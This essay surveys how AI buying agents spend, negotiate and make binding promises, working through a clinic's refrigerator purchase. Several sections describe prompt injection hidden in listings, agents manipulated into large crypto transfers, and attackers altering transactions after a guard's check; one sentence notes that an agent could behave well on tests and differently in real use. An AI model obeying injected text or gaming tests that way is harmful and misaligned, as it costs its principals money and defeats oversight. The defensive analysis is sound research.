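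Spending needs a further rule. Suppose the clinic's agent hires two buying agents and gives each a limit of £2,000. Neither limit is wider than the clinic's, but together they allow £4,000 of spending. If *B* is the agent's own limit, *x* is what it spends itself and *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are the budgets it hands out, it has to keep

*x* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … ≤ *B*.

A seller who sees only one branch of the chain can't check this sum, so someone has to keep a running total. The clinic's card issuer is the obvious candidate because all the payments pass through it.

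Revoking authority is harder than delegating it because a signed mandate is a file, and the clinic can't recall every copy. If the manager finds a refrigerator elsewhere on Wednesday, Monday's mandate will still pass a signature check. One remedy is to issue mandates that last an hour and renew them, which limits how long an unwanted one stays valid but stops the agent's work if the renewal system fails. Sellers can also check each mandate's serial number against a list of cancelled mandates before accepting it. They have to check every mandate in the chain, since cancelling the clinic's mandate should also cancel any its agent issued.

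The clinic can also ask its card issuer to cancel the payment token. This is the surest way to stop further payments, because it works even if the reseller never checks a list. It doesn't affect permissions unrelated to payment, such as opening the loading bay, and it can't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

### Why a valid signature may not help

Prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text it reads for an instruction, works because a language model receives its principal's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Developers can label the two and train the model to ignore orders in the material, but this only makes the model more likely to ignore them and doesn't guarantee that it will. A buying agent can hardly avoid material that might contain such orders, because it works with listings, invoices and messages from sellers.

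Suppose a sentence hidden in a listing causes the clinic's agent to order two refrigerators. The agent signs the order with its own key. The signature passes verification, which checks only that the agent approved the order, not why.

The mandate limits the damage. It allows one refrigerator, so a reseller who checks the mandate will reject an order for two, and it names the bank account to be paid, so the agent can't send the money to a thief. But if the reseller's agent talks the clinic's agent into paying £2,000 for a worn-out machine, the purchase still satisfies every field in the mandate.

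Agents with direct control of cryptocurrency have made large transfers with nothing outside the model to stop them. Bankrbot, an assistant that makes cryptocurrency transactions on instructions posted to social media, transferred about $150,000 in tokens after someone manipulated the instructions that reached it. Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own wallet, meant to make a small gift to a stranger but mistakenly gave away tokens priced at about $450,000. Both transfers were signed with valid keys. A per-transfer cap enforced by the wallet could have stopped either one without anyone having to work out what had gone wrong inside the agent.

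### Limits inside and outside the model

The clinic can write "never spend more than £2,000" in its agent's instructions, or have its card issuer decline any payment above £2,000. The card limit works whatever the model does, while the written instruction works only if the model follows it every time, even when it reads text designed to make it disobey. Instructions are still useful because they keep the agent from wasting time on £3,000 machines and can cover matters that no card issuer could check.

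Outside limits also vary in strength. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) compared several of them on a test blockchain, using a wallet holding about $1.85 million in cryptocurrency. The agent could only propose transactions, and a separate guard program held the signing key. Ghosh wrote 260 scenarios, 140 harmful and 120 harmless. He counted a scenario as harmful if, with no guard, more than $1 reached an attacker or an unusable account, or the wallet lost ownership of its vault. The harmful scenarios included invoices that named the attacker's account and exchanges that paid out almost nothing.

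| Guard | Attacks prevented | Harmless transactions passed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| List of approved contracts and recipients | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Trial run with spending rules | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Trial run, spending rules and conditions at execution | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

The trial run shows what a transaction would do if it went through immediately. The guard works out *V*, the value leaving the wallet other than payments to approved recipients, and *L*, the part of the wallet's value that disappears without explanation. With the settings in these experiments, it signs only if

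*L* ≤ 0.03*V* + $25

and the session's total losses stay within $5,000. The agent may therefore lose at most $325 in fees and price movements when it exchanges $10,000 of one currency for another.

The trial run did badly on its own because attackers can change things between the check and the transaction. They did so in 50 scenarios, for instance by raising the fee on a token they controlled, and the trial run missed all 50. Ghosh's full guard attaches conditions to the transaction itself, such as the minimum that the recipient must receive, and the wallet cancels the whole transaction if any condition fails. With this guard, the attackers gained nothing in any of the 50 scenarios.

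The full guard failed in nine scenarios. In each, the agent made 20 to 30 exchanges that each lost about 1.8 per cent. Every exchange was within the 3 per cent rule, so only the $5,000 session budget could stop the losses. If each exchange lost $180, the guard would allow 27 and refuse the twenty-eighth. A clinic that capped each payment but not the weekly total would have the same weakness.

Ghosh also had a Claude model review the proposed transactions in 120 of the scenarios. It prevented 58.3 per cent of the attacks, while the full guard prevented 93.3 per cent on the same set. Seeing the results of the trial run helped the model spot a fake exchange, but made it worse at catching an exchange that the attacker altered after the check. It approved two of five such attacks without the results and all five with them, because the results accurately described the exchange before it was altered.

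In a smaller test of 20 episodes, two Claude models operated the wallet themselves. Both ignored a forged invoice, but both proposed a deposit into a fake service for moving money between blockchains, and the guard blocked the deposit. Capable models may resist many injections, but an outside limit is still useful when the fraud looks just like a legitimate service.

Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, and warns that 93.6 per cent is not an estimate of how the guard would perform in real use. The ranking in the table also depends on the mix of attacks. The list of approved contracts did well partly because most attacks used contracts that weren't on it. The clearest finding is that a limit should apply when the money moves, because an earlier check may no longer hold.

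### Rules and judgement

A computer can check whether an order is for "at most £2,000", but not whether it is for "a sound refrigerator". *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) calls a rule objective if a program can verify compliance, as with a ban on sending money to a particular account. A ban on sending money to people the user doesn't like is subjective, because someone has to interpret it.

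The clinic can turn some of its judgement into rules. It could require a model from an approved list, a machine less than five years old and an engineer's certificate from the past month. These rules would exclude the drinks cooler and many worn-out machines. But they would also exclude a sound six-year-old refrigerator and allow a faulty newer one that a careless engineer had certified.

Writing rules often moves the judgement elsewhere instead of removing it. Ghosh's guard refused the fake transfer service because money went out and nothing came back immediately. It would refuse a genuine transfer service for the same reason unless the owner had put that service on an approved list, and someone has to judge which services belong on the list.

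An agent can refer some decisions back to a person. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) notes that someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget, not every choice the agent makes within it. The open standard it describes records the terms an agent accepts and halts riskier choices until a person approves them. In Hua and colleagues' system, an approval covers one exact action, so permission to send a particular email to Alice does not extend to a different message or recipient. How reliable an approval is depends on the information in front of the person and the channel that carries it.

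If the clinic's manager had to approve every step, the agent would save her little work. A sensible division would let the agent search and haggle freely, have the card issuer enforce the £2,000 limit, and ask the manager to check the refrigerator's photographs and service record before the agent commits. The agent would still decide the price, and the limit wouldn't stop it from paying £2,000 to a reseller who would have accepted £1,300.

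## Negotiating when the other side has different interests

A buyer's reservation price is the most she will pay, and a seller's is the least he will accept. In the refrigerator sale, the clinic's is £2,000 and the reseller's is £1,200. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) explains that when both prices are private, neither side knows whether a deal is possible or how much room there is for one. Each has to work this out from the other's behaviour. The clinic therefore needs its £2,000 limit to be kept private as well as enforced. The card issuer can enforce the limit, but it can't stop the clinic's agent from revealing it to the reseller.

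### What faithful representation means

ARIA wants agents to be people's "faithful representatives". In a negotiation, an agent represents its principal faithfully if it gets a good result and follows the principal's security policy. The clinic's policy might be to pay at most £2,000, keep that figure private, and not mention that the old refrigerator broke down on Monday.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) takes a more detailed definition from American agency law, which governs people who act for others. The agent must reject terms worse than the principal's limit (loyalty), take only the steps the principal has authorised (obedience), keep confidences, make no false claims and pursue the remedies open to it. An agent could breach all five duties while closing every deal it was given.

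In the refrigerator sale, ARIA's four components would run in order, with each step's output becoming the next step's input:

1. Gather requirements. The manager asks for "a decent vaccine fridge by Friday", and the agent works out the policy above.
2. Negotiate. The two agents agree on £1,600 and a week's temperature readings.
3. Choose a secure protocol. The agent arranges for the money to stay in escrow until the readings arrive.
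4. Report back. The agent sends the manager a short summary with the signed offer and the readings.

A mistake in the first step can go uncorrected through all the later ones. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which Claude models traded employees' belongings, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The models had interviewed each person for less than ten minutes and couldn't ask more questions afterward.

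ARIA plans to score agents in its Arena jointly on utility (how well they complete a task) and security (how well they keep to their security policy). Some entrants will play as red teams, whose only aim is to make other agents break their policies. Innovate UK Business Connect gave the third quarter of 2026 as the planned launch date.

Either score is easy to maximise alone. An agent that refuses to talk leaks nothing, and one that accepts the first offer always gets a deal. Liu demonstrated this with simple rule-based programs that negotiated refunds, bills and sales against a rule-based counterparty. In the table, a surplus of 1 is the best result a faithful agent could get, and 0 is a deal exactly at the principal's limit. Faithful success means the right outcome with no breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

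| Program | Deals reached | Average surplus | Faithful success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 82% | 0.70 | 92% |
| Careful, but states its limit | 60% | 0.00 | 0% |
| Never concedes | 3% | 0.02 | 13% |
| Accepts the first offer | 100% | −1.48 | 0% |

### What a secret limit is worth

At a price *P*, the clinic's share of the £800 that the sale creates is

(2,000 − *P*) / 800.

Splitting the gain evenly, at a price of £1,600, gives the clinic £400. Now suppose its agent writes, "We can go up to £2,000, but we'd prefer less." The reseller can then hold out for £2,000, which leaves the clinic with no gain. The clinic has lost £400, but every check on the payment passes because its agent bought the right machine from the right seller within the limit. At £2,000 the clinic gains nothing even if the refrigerator works, so if there is any chance of a fault, it would on average be better off not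 buying.

The second row of Liu's table shows the same loss. The careful program kept its strategy but added one sentence stating its limit, and its surplus fell from 0.70 to zero. Liu then tested 17 language models with weights that anyone can download. Depending on the model, they revealed the limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, and 16 of the 17 revealed it more often than they broke it. In one negotiation, a broadband company offered a customer a $140 credit. Her agent asked for $165 but added that she would take legal or regulatory steps unless she got at least $145, and she got $145.

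Overall, 48 per cent of the agreements these models reached breached at least one duty. Liu didn't test the leading commercial models, and turned off or limited reasoning in the tested models that had it. The scripted counterparty also exploits every disclosure, which today's models often fail to do. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which tested models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the better-informed side got the smaller share of the value, contrary to standard bargaining theory. Similarly, in Project Deal, an agent playing a down-on-his-luck cowboy advertised that it had up to $100 for a bicycle, but the seller's agent asked for only $75 and they settled on $65.

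The clinic shouldn't rely on such mildness. A reseller doesn't need a better model to exploit a revealed limit, because a few lines of ordinary code can hold the price at that limit.

An agent's offers can reveal a limit it never states. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent is negotiating a health insurance premium with a private budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40 per cent of the first. If the increases keep shrinking at that rate, the offers will level off at about $3,017, so the insurer can guess the budget closely. Adding carefully chosen randomness to the offers made such guesses 43 to 50 per cent less accurate, and the agent still reached a deal in about 90 per cent of negotiations.

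### What newer models have fixed

In 2025 some agents couldn't reliably stay within a budget. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models by having them negotiate the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other, with budgets ranging from 20 per cent below the wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price. GPT-3.5 went over budget in about 6 per cent of cases and the small model Qwen2.5-7B in about 12 per cent. Some buyers paid more than the retail price, often because they told the seller their budget when asked.

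The best current models have largely overcome the first of these failures. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models real digital dollars to buy data from simulated sellers. Seven passed all 27 tasks that tested buying within a budget. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each failed only one of the benchmark's 80 payment tasks, and none of the three overspent or paid wrongly.

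Resistance to crude manipulation has improved too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents ordered from restaurants and hired contractors. Some businesses put fake awards, fake reviews or prompt injections in their descriptions. GPT-4o and two small open models were highly vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a new model, was almost immune.

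Subtler tricks still work on many agents. Nine of the 12 models Chen and colleagues tested fell for a seller's trap at least once. When a seller asked the models to pay again for data they had already bought, they paid in 52 of 108 cases. GPT-6 Astra avoided every trap it met, while GPT-6 Luna passed only two of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers. The tests used tiny payments and ran each model once per task, and BlockRun, the company behind them, operates the service through which the models ran. Even with these limits, the results vary so much by model that it is hard to generalize about what AI agents can do with money.

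The evidence that agents are getting better at negotiating a good price is much weaker. They usually reach a deal. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), they agreed 98.9 per cent of the time, though they took about three rounds where ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, from May 2026, measured how the two sides divided the value when a buyer's agent faced a seller that always opened above the buyer's limit. As the buyer's agent, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always reached a deal and nearly always gave the seller almost all the value. In the refrigerator sale, the buyer would pay close to £2,000.

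Microsoft also scored the process separately, comparing each step with what a competent negotiator would have done, to distinguish skill from luck. The older GPT-4.1 was careless in 95 per cent of the marketplace tasks. The three newer models were mostly diligent, gathering information and making counter-offers, but they still got poor prices about 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-5.4 to bargain harder for its user raised its share of the value by only 12 percentage points. All three newer models have since had successors. Chen and colleagues' tasks don't show whether the newest models bargain better, because those tasks involve checking sellers' offers more than haggling over them.

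Bansal and colleagues found another weakness that may matter more than how well an agent haggles. Their agents chose the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. A quick reply helped a business ten to thirty times as much as a better offer. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. The models in this experiment are all over a year old, but a clinic could test its own agent for the same weakness in an afternoon.

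### When a genuine seller overcharges

Overcharging means taking more than the listed or agreed price. A reseller who asks for £2,000 and gets it has done nothing wrong. But suppose the two agents settle on £1,600, and the total at the reseller's checkout is £1,720, including a "cold-chain handling fee". The reseller's company is real, his signature is valid and the total is within the clinic's mandate. If the clinic's agent signs without comparing the checkout with the agreement, the clinic pays £120 more than the agreed price.

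*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) sorts fraud against agents into 20 classes. In six of them, identity checks don't help because the seller is who it claims to be. The seller may overcharge, charge some customers more than others, invent a fee, add charges gradually, collect twice when a payment is retried, or deliver a cheaper service than the customer paid for.

The detectors caught every case of double collection, since a second payment for the same request is easy to spot. But they flagged only 3 per cent of the overcharging cases, a lower rate than the 6.5 per cent of honest sessions they flagged by mistake. Overcharging was harder to detect because honest prices also change. In the simulated traffic, about 15 per cent of honest purchases cost at least 15 per cent more than the original quote, while overcharging sellers added between 15 and 70 per cent. Catching more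 overcharging cases would have meant refusing roughly a fifth of legitimate payments.

Srivastava and Paul generated these cases from summary data on real payments, so the 3 per cent figure is little evidence of how common or detectable overcharging is elsewhere. It does illustrate why a general fraud filter is a poor substitute for a fixed price. If the reseller signs an offer of £1,600 including all fees, the clinic's agent can reject a bill for £1,720 without using statistics.

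A person could check the bill instead, but only if the purchase is large enough to justify the cost. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's data was $0.007, and one human review cost 143 times as much, or about a dollar. That is a small expense when buying a refrigerator but far too much for a single web request. Agents that make thousands of tiny purchases will need automatic checks of receipts and list prices, and those checks are simple to write. It is harder to detect a seller that charges full price for a cheaper service, because none of the payment records Srivastava and Paul modelled would reveal it.

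### Free conversation or fixed forms

ARIA leaves open whether agents can safely negotiate in ordinary language or should use something more constrained. A constrained format might be a form with fields only for the item, price and delivery date.

Agents that negotiate in free language can find deals that nobody designed a form for. The reseller might take £100 off if the clinic can wait until Monday, or include a spare thermometer that he can't sell separately. In Project Deal, 69 people's agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without any set protocol, including one for a colleague to spend a day with somebody's dog. Samuele Marro, Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa found that agents that don't trust each other can also negotiate useful contracts and write them as programs that enforce the terms, according to *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, ARIA's interview with Marro about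 the project, which ARIA funded. This is evidence that agents can do it, but Marro gives no success rates, so it tells us little about how often they get it right.

Free language also makes it easier for an attacker to manipulate an agent. In Liu's tests, prompt injection was the most effective purely verbal tactic, raising the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points. A form that accepts only a number and a date prevents an attacker from hiding an instruction in a message, and an agent from mentioning its limit.

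Fixed rules can also remove the incentive to lie. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested procedures that match participants according to the preferences they report. The models behaved as the designers intended more consistently than people do when honesty was the best strategy, but they misreported extensively when the rules rewarded it.

Agents negotiating a price can gain by misreporting their limits. Suppose the clinic will pay up to £2,000, the reseller will accept as little as £1,200, and a neutral program collects both limits in secret and sets the price halfway between them. If both agents are honest, the price is £1,600. If the clinic's agent reports £1,600 as its limit, the price falls to £1,400 and the clinic saves £200. But if the reseller's agent also exaggerates and reports £1,700, the program finds no overlap, and the two sides lose a sale that would have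 gained them £800 in total. A safer program could propose a price that neither side can influence, such as last month's average for that model, and let each agent accept or decline. Neither agent could then gain by lying, but the sale could still be lost. If the average were £2,100, for example, the clinic would decline.

Requiring AI agents to follow a strict format does not make them good negotiators. In *PrefBench* (2026), AI sellers could act only through structured moves. They followed the format and sought agreement, but still priced badly.

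A mixture of ordinary text and structured offers seems best for the refrigerator. In Bansal and colleagues' market, agents could ask questions in ordinary text, but a business had to make its offer in a structured proposal listing items, quantities and prices, and the customer's agent paid by citing that proposal. The clinic's agent could discuss delivery and service history in ordinary text, but accept a price only if it appeared in a structured proposal. Reviewed templates would help with common purchases, as *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests, because even perfect enforcement can't fix an agreement with the wrong terms.

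The clinic can also withhold its full limit from the model that negotiates. Liu added a guard that checked binding steps, and it stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements but did nothing about disclosure, since it didn't read the messages. If the manager instead tells the agent only that it may spend £1,600 and must ask her before going higher, £1,600 is the most it can reveal. The clinic will occasionally lose a deal this way, when the reseller won't go below £1,700 and the manager isn't available to approve it.

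### When one side has the better agent

Zhu and colleagues found that weaker agents cost their users money both as buyers and as sellers. They compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, with deals in which a weaker model replaced one of the copies. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more, and weaker sellers received 7 to 14 per cent less. These percentages compare average payments of well over a million dollars, so they mostly reflect the property deals. All the models tested are now old.

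Project Deal is better evidence, because real people were selling things they owned. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same participants. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large, since the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

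The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for everyone else, on a scale where 4 is even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Instructions didn't appear to make up for a weaker agent either, since telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices aggressive sellers had set.

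This was a friendly market among colleagues. A bigger model also isn't always a better representative. Liu found that faithful success tended to rise with size within a family of models, but no size trend was statistically significant. Current models still differ in quality. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for the same data, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Quality can also be expensive. On Chen and colleagues' research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 used about $2.20 of computing per question, compared with 1.5 cents for GPT-6 Luna.

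People with weaker agents will therefore probably get worse deals on average, at least where prices are negotiable. The gap may be widest between businesses and their customers, because a reseller can test his agent on hundreds of buyers, while the clinic buys a refrigerator perhaps once in ten years.

 

Shared rules could narrow the gap even if some agents remain more capable than others. A marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and release them together, so that a worse offer can't win by arriving first. It could require sellers to state the full price, including fees, in a signed offer. Its forms could also have no field for the buyer's budget, although a seller could still ask about it in conversation.

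People also need a way to notice a bad deal. The agent's report to the clinic could compare the £1,600 with recent prices for the same model. A similar comparison would have helped the owner of the $38 bicycle. But sellers can also read published prices, and may use them to keep their own prices up.

Testing would help buyers choose an agent. Chen and colleagues recommend basing a model's spending authority on its measured performance. Published scores for price, confidentiality and resistance to tricks would let a clinic with no technical staff do this, provided the testers kept changing the tasks so that developers couldn't train for them.

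None of this helps someone who can't afford a good agent. ARIA recognises that its tools could deepen inequality unless everyone has access to them, and it plans computing credits and grants for smaller teams in the Arena. These would go to teams that build agents, so the clinic would benefit only if one of them offered it a capable agent cheaply. A simpler protection for everyday goods is to post the same price for every buyer, so that someone with a weak agent pays no more than someone with a strong one. This works less well for used refrigerators, because each has its own age and history, and some haggling is probably unavoidable.

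## How agents can make promises that bind

Once the two agents have agreed on a price of £1,600, either the clinic or the reseller has to go first. If the clinic pays first, the reseller can keep both the money and the refrigerator, and if the reseller delivers first, the clinic can keep the refrigerator without paying. The table shows what each side gains or loses, given that the refrigerator is worth £2,000 to the clinic and costs the reseller £1,200.

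| | Reseller delivers | Reseller doesn't deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic pays | Clinic +£400, reseller +£400 | Clinic −£1,600, reseller +£1,600 |
| Clinic doesn't pay | Clinic +£2,000, reseller −£1,200 | Both £0 |

Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If both reason this way, there is no sale and they lose £800 between them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the reseller's agent writes "we will ship on Friday", it is only stating its intent, and no number in the table changes. A commitment is credible if the other side can verify that the promiser can't break it or would lose too much by breaking it.

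A legal contract falls between the two. It lets the clinic sue once the reseller has broken his word, but the clinic must then find him, prove its case and collect the money. If that would cost £3,000, a reseller who owes £1,600 can guess that the clinic won't sue. Chan and colleagues count legal contracts as commitment devices, which seems right for large sums and reachable defendants. For a small sale to a stranger abroad, a contract may give little more assurance than the message about Friday.

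### How good the evidence has to be

With escrow, the reseller gets nothing if he sends nothing. But he can still ship a worthless machine and hope that nobody proves it. Let *p* be the price, *c* the cost of supplying a sound machine, and *q* the chance that the clinic proves the fraud before the escrow pays out. An honest seller earns *p* − *c*. A seller who ships junk, which costs him nothing, keeps the payment with probability 1 − *q*, so he earns (1 − *q*)*p* on average. Honesty pays when

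*p* − *c* ≥ (1 − *q*)*p*, which simplifies to *qp* ≥ *c*.

For the refrigerator, *q* must be at least 1,200 / 1,600, or 0.75. A lower price makes cheating more tempting, so a buyer who negotiates one needs a better inspection. If the clinic's agent had haggled the reseller down to £1,300, he would earn only £100 by being honest, and *q* would have to be at least 0.92.

A 75 per cent chance of proving a hidden fault is a lot to ask. The reseller can make up for weaker evidence by adding a deposit *D*, which he loses if the clinic proves fraud. The condition becomes

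*q*(*p* + *D*) ≥ *c*.

If the clinic has only an even chance of proving fraud, a deposit of £800 is enough.

Deposits also put honest sellers at risk. Suppose the escrow service wrongly finds fraud in 5 per cent of honest sales. Honesty then no longer guarantees payment, so the 0.5 in the calculation falls to 0.45 and the deposit has to rise to about £1,070. The honest reseller would lose an average of about £133 of his £400 profit to these mistakes.

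The clinic can cheat too, by reporting a fault in a machine that works. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (Schwartzbach, 2020) describes an escrow that discourages fraud by both buyer and seller. A buyer who disputes a sale has to add a wager. The seller can then concede, in which case the buyer gets back both the price and the wager, or match the wager and send the case to an arbiter. The winner receives the price and recovers their wager, while the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

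If the arbiter is wrong with probability *e*, an honest seller will fight a false claim only if (1 − *e*)*p* is more than *eW*. A dishonest seller will give in only if *ep* is less than (1 − *e*)*W*. The wager therefore has to satisfy

*ep* / (1 − *e*) < *W* < (1 − *e*)*p* / *e*.

For the refrigerator, any wager between £400 and £6,400 works if the arbiter is wrong a fifth of the time. No wager works if the arbiter is wrong half the time or more. Below that error rate, a wager equal to the price always works. In theory, nobody then needs the arbiter, because cheats give in and honest buyers have nothing to dispute.

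Schwartzbach assumes that both sides care only about money. Both also need enough money to place the wager, and a clinic that has just spent its equipment budget may not have another £1,600, even if the machine is plainly broken. Escrow returns only the price, so covering £10,000 of spoiled vaccines would take insurance or some other form of compensation.

### Escrow without an escrow agent

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to its code. The clinic's agent can read the code before paying, and the reseller can't quietly change it afterwards. Smart contracts also suit promises that depend on what other people do. Ten clinics could each pledge £200 towards a shared generator, and the program would return every pledge unless the total reached £2,000. Chan and colleagues compare such arrangements, called assurance contracts, to Kickstarter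 campaigns.

Smart contracts work best when the goods are digital. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018) describes a design in which both sides leave deposits and the program itself can detect whether the seller sent false data. Honesty is then the only stable outcome, however small the deposits, and nobody has to mediate. But a program can't inspect a compressor, so a smart contract for the refrigerator would have to rely on a sensor or a human arbiter, and it would be only as accurate as they are.

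### Reading the other side's code

Agents can back a promise with escrow, as people have for centuries. Because they are software, they can also make promises that people mostly can't. ARIA lists verifiably erasing a memory, changing a goal and reducing the set of actions the agent can take. An agent can also open its code to inspection or let the other side run a copy of it.

Open-source game theory studies what happens when programs can read each other's code before they act. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects, which here means withholding the money or the machine. If the clinic and the reseller both use this program, the sale goes through. Neither can gain by switching to another program, because the other side's program would then defect, leaving the switcher with at most £0 instead of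 £400. But the code must match exactly, so an extra space in one copy would make both programs defect.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied less strict programs. Their DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. When two DUPOCs meet, the result of each search seems to depend on the result of the other. The researchers asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95 per cent guessed that both searches would fail and both programs would defect.

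Two DUPOCs cooperate, provided the maximum proof length is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says, roughly, that if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. A short proof that both DUPOCs cooperate would cause both to cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists. CUPOD is a more trusting program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. By the same reasoning, two CUPODs find a proof that both will defect, so they both defect.

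A DUPOC is a program that defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and a CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Critch and colleagues couldn't determine what happens when the two meet. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the DUPOC defects and the CUPOD cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into an equally long one, so the two programs must act in opposite ways. Since a DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, it must be the one that defects. An agent that opens its code to strangers should therefore ask for evidence of cooperation, since one that gives strangers the benefit of the doubt can lose out.

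These results depend on the strong assumptions that each program sees all the code the other actually runs, that the proof system proves only true statements, and that the programs control the payment and the delivery. The first assumption again requires special hardware. It is also far harder to prove things about a large language model than about a ten-line program. A model can get around this by writing a short program to act in its place. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote Python programs that read their opponents' code and adapted to it.

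Disclosing only part of an agent's code may achieve nothing. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, the stable outcomes are the same as with no disclosure. If a reseller publishes the code that haggles but not the code that books the courier, the clinic learns nothing about whether he will ship. Tests have a similar weakness, because an agent that can tell a test from a real sale can behave well on every test and differently in the sale.

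### Running a copy of the other side

A trusted machine can't stop two agents from cheating in a sale by running the sale with copies of both and showing the real agents the result. The real agents know that they are real and that their choices can no longer influence each other, so both cheat.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by letting the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on, with a small chance at each level that no further simulation runs. Agents at that level must then act without knowing whether they are real or copies that other agents are watching.

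Let *s* be the chance that the machine runs a further simulation at each level. An agent about to act is real with probability 1 − *s*. Suppose both agents follow the rule "perform, unless some simulation below showed cheating". If the clinic's agent cheats and is real, the clinic gains £2,000. If it is a copy, the agents above see it cheat, so the real sale fails and the clinic gains nothing. Cheating is worth (1 − *s*) × £2,000 on average, while paying is worth £400. Paying is at least as good once *s* reaches 0.8, and the same calculation for the reseller gives a threshold of 0.75.

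Kovarik and colleagues proved that this arrangement is equivalent to playing the same game over and over without knowing which round will be the last. So strangers who trade only once can get some of the benefits of a long business relationship.

The copies must be unable to tell that they are copies. This is possible for simple decisions. In one of the paper's examples, two donors each write a program that reads a list of numbers and outputs a donation, and a trusted third party runs both. It would be much harder with an agent that can access its owner's bank account, because the machine would have to imitate the bank convincingly. It would be harder still with a shopping agent that can browse the web.

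### Promising to forget

Suppose the reseller discovers how to predict compressor failures from temperature logs and offers the method to a manufacturer. The manufacturer can't judge what the method is worth without seeing it, and once it has seen the method it no longer needs to pay. This is the disclosure paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962.

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) model a solution as an imaginary pill that makes a player forget chosen information. The pill works only once, the other players can see him take it, and he can't recover the memory later. A buyer puts money in escrow and examines a secret. If he likes it, he keeps it and the seller gets paid. Otherwise he takes the pill and gets his money back.

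Unlike a person, an agent can run inside secure hardware that deletes its memory unless both sides accept a deal. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) worked out what this would be worth. Suppose a reseller's method is worth £100,000 if a manufacturer invests in it and £40,000 otherwise. With no protection, the reseller reveals nothing and earns £40,000. If the two sides' agents can meet inside the hardware, he can reveal everything safely. The two sides split the extra £60,000 equally, so he earns £70,000.

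The secret mustn't be worth so much that the hardware's operators would steal it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing it so that *k* providers would have to collude. If each theft has a chance *d* of detection and each provider would pay a penalty *C*, stealing doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

*kC* × [1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ] / (1 − *d*)ᵏ.

With a penalty of £1 million and a 50% chance of detection, one provider can protect a secret worth £1 million, and three can protect one worth £21 million. But this assumes that each detection is independent. If all three providers used the same flawed chip, a single undetected attack could defeat them all.

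Provable forgetting could also encourage people to share medical information. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of an AI system looking for blood donors, who may be reluctant to reveal their HIV status. But the promise to forget has to cover every copy of the information, including any that the agent sent elsewhere.

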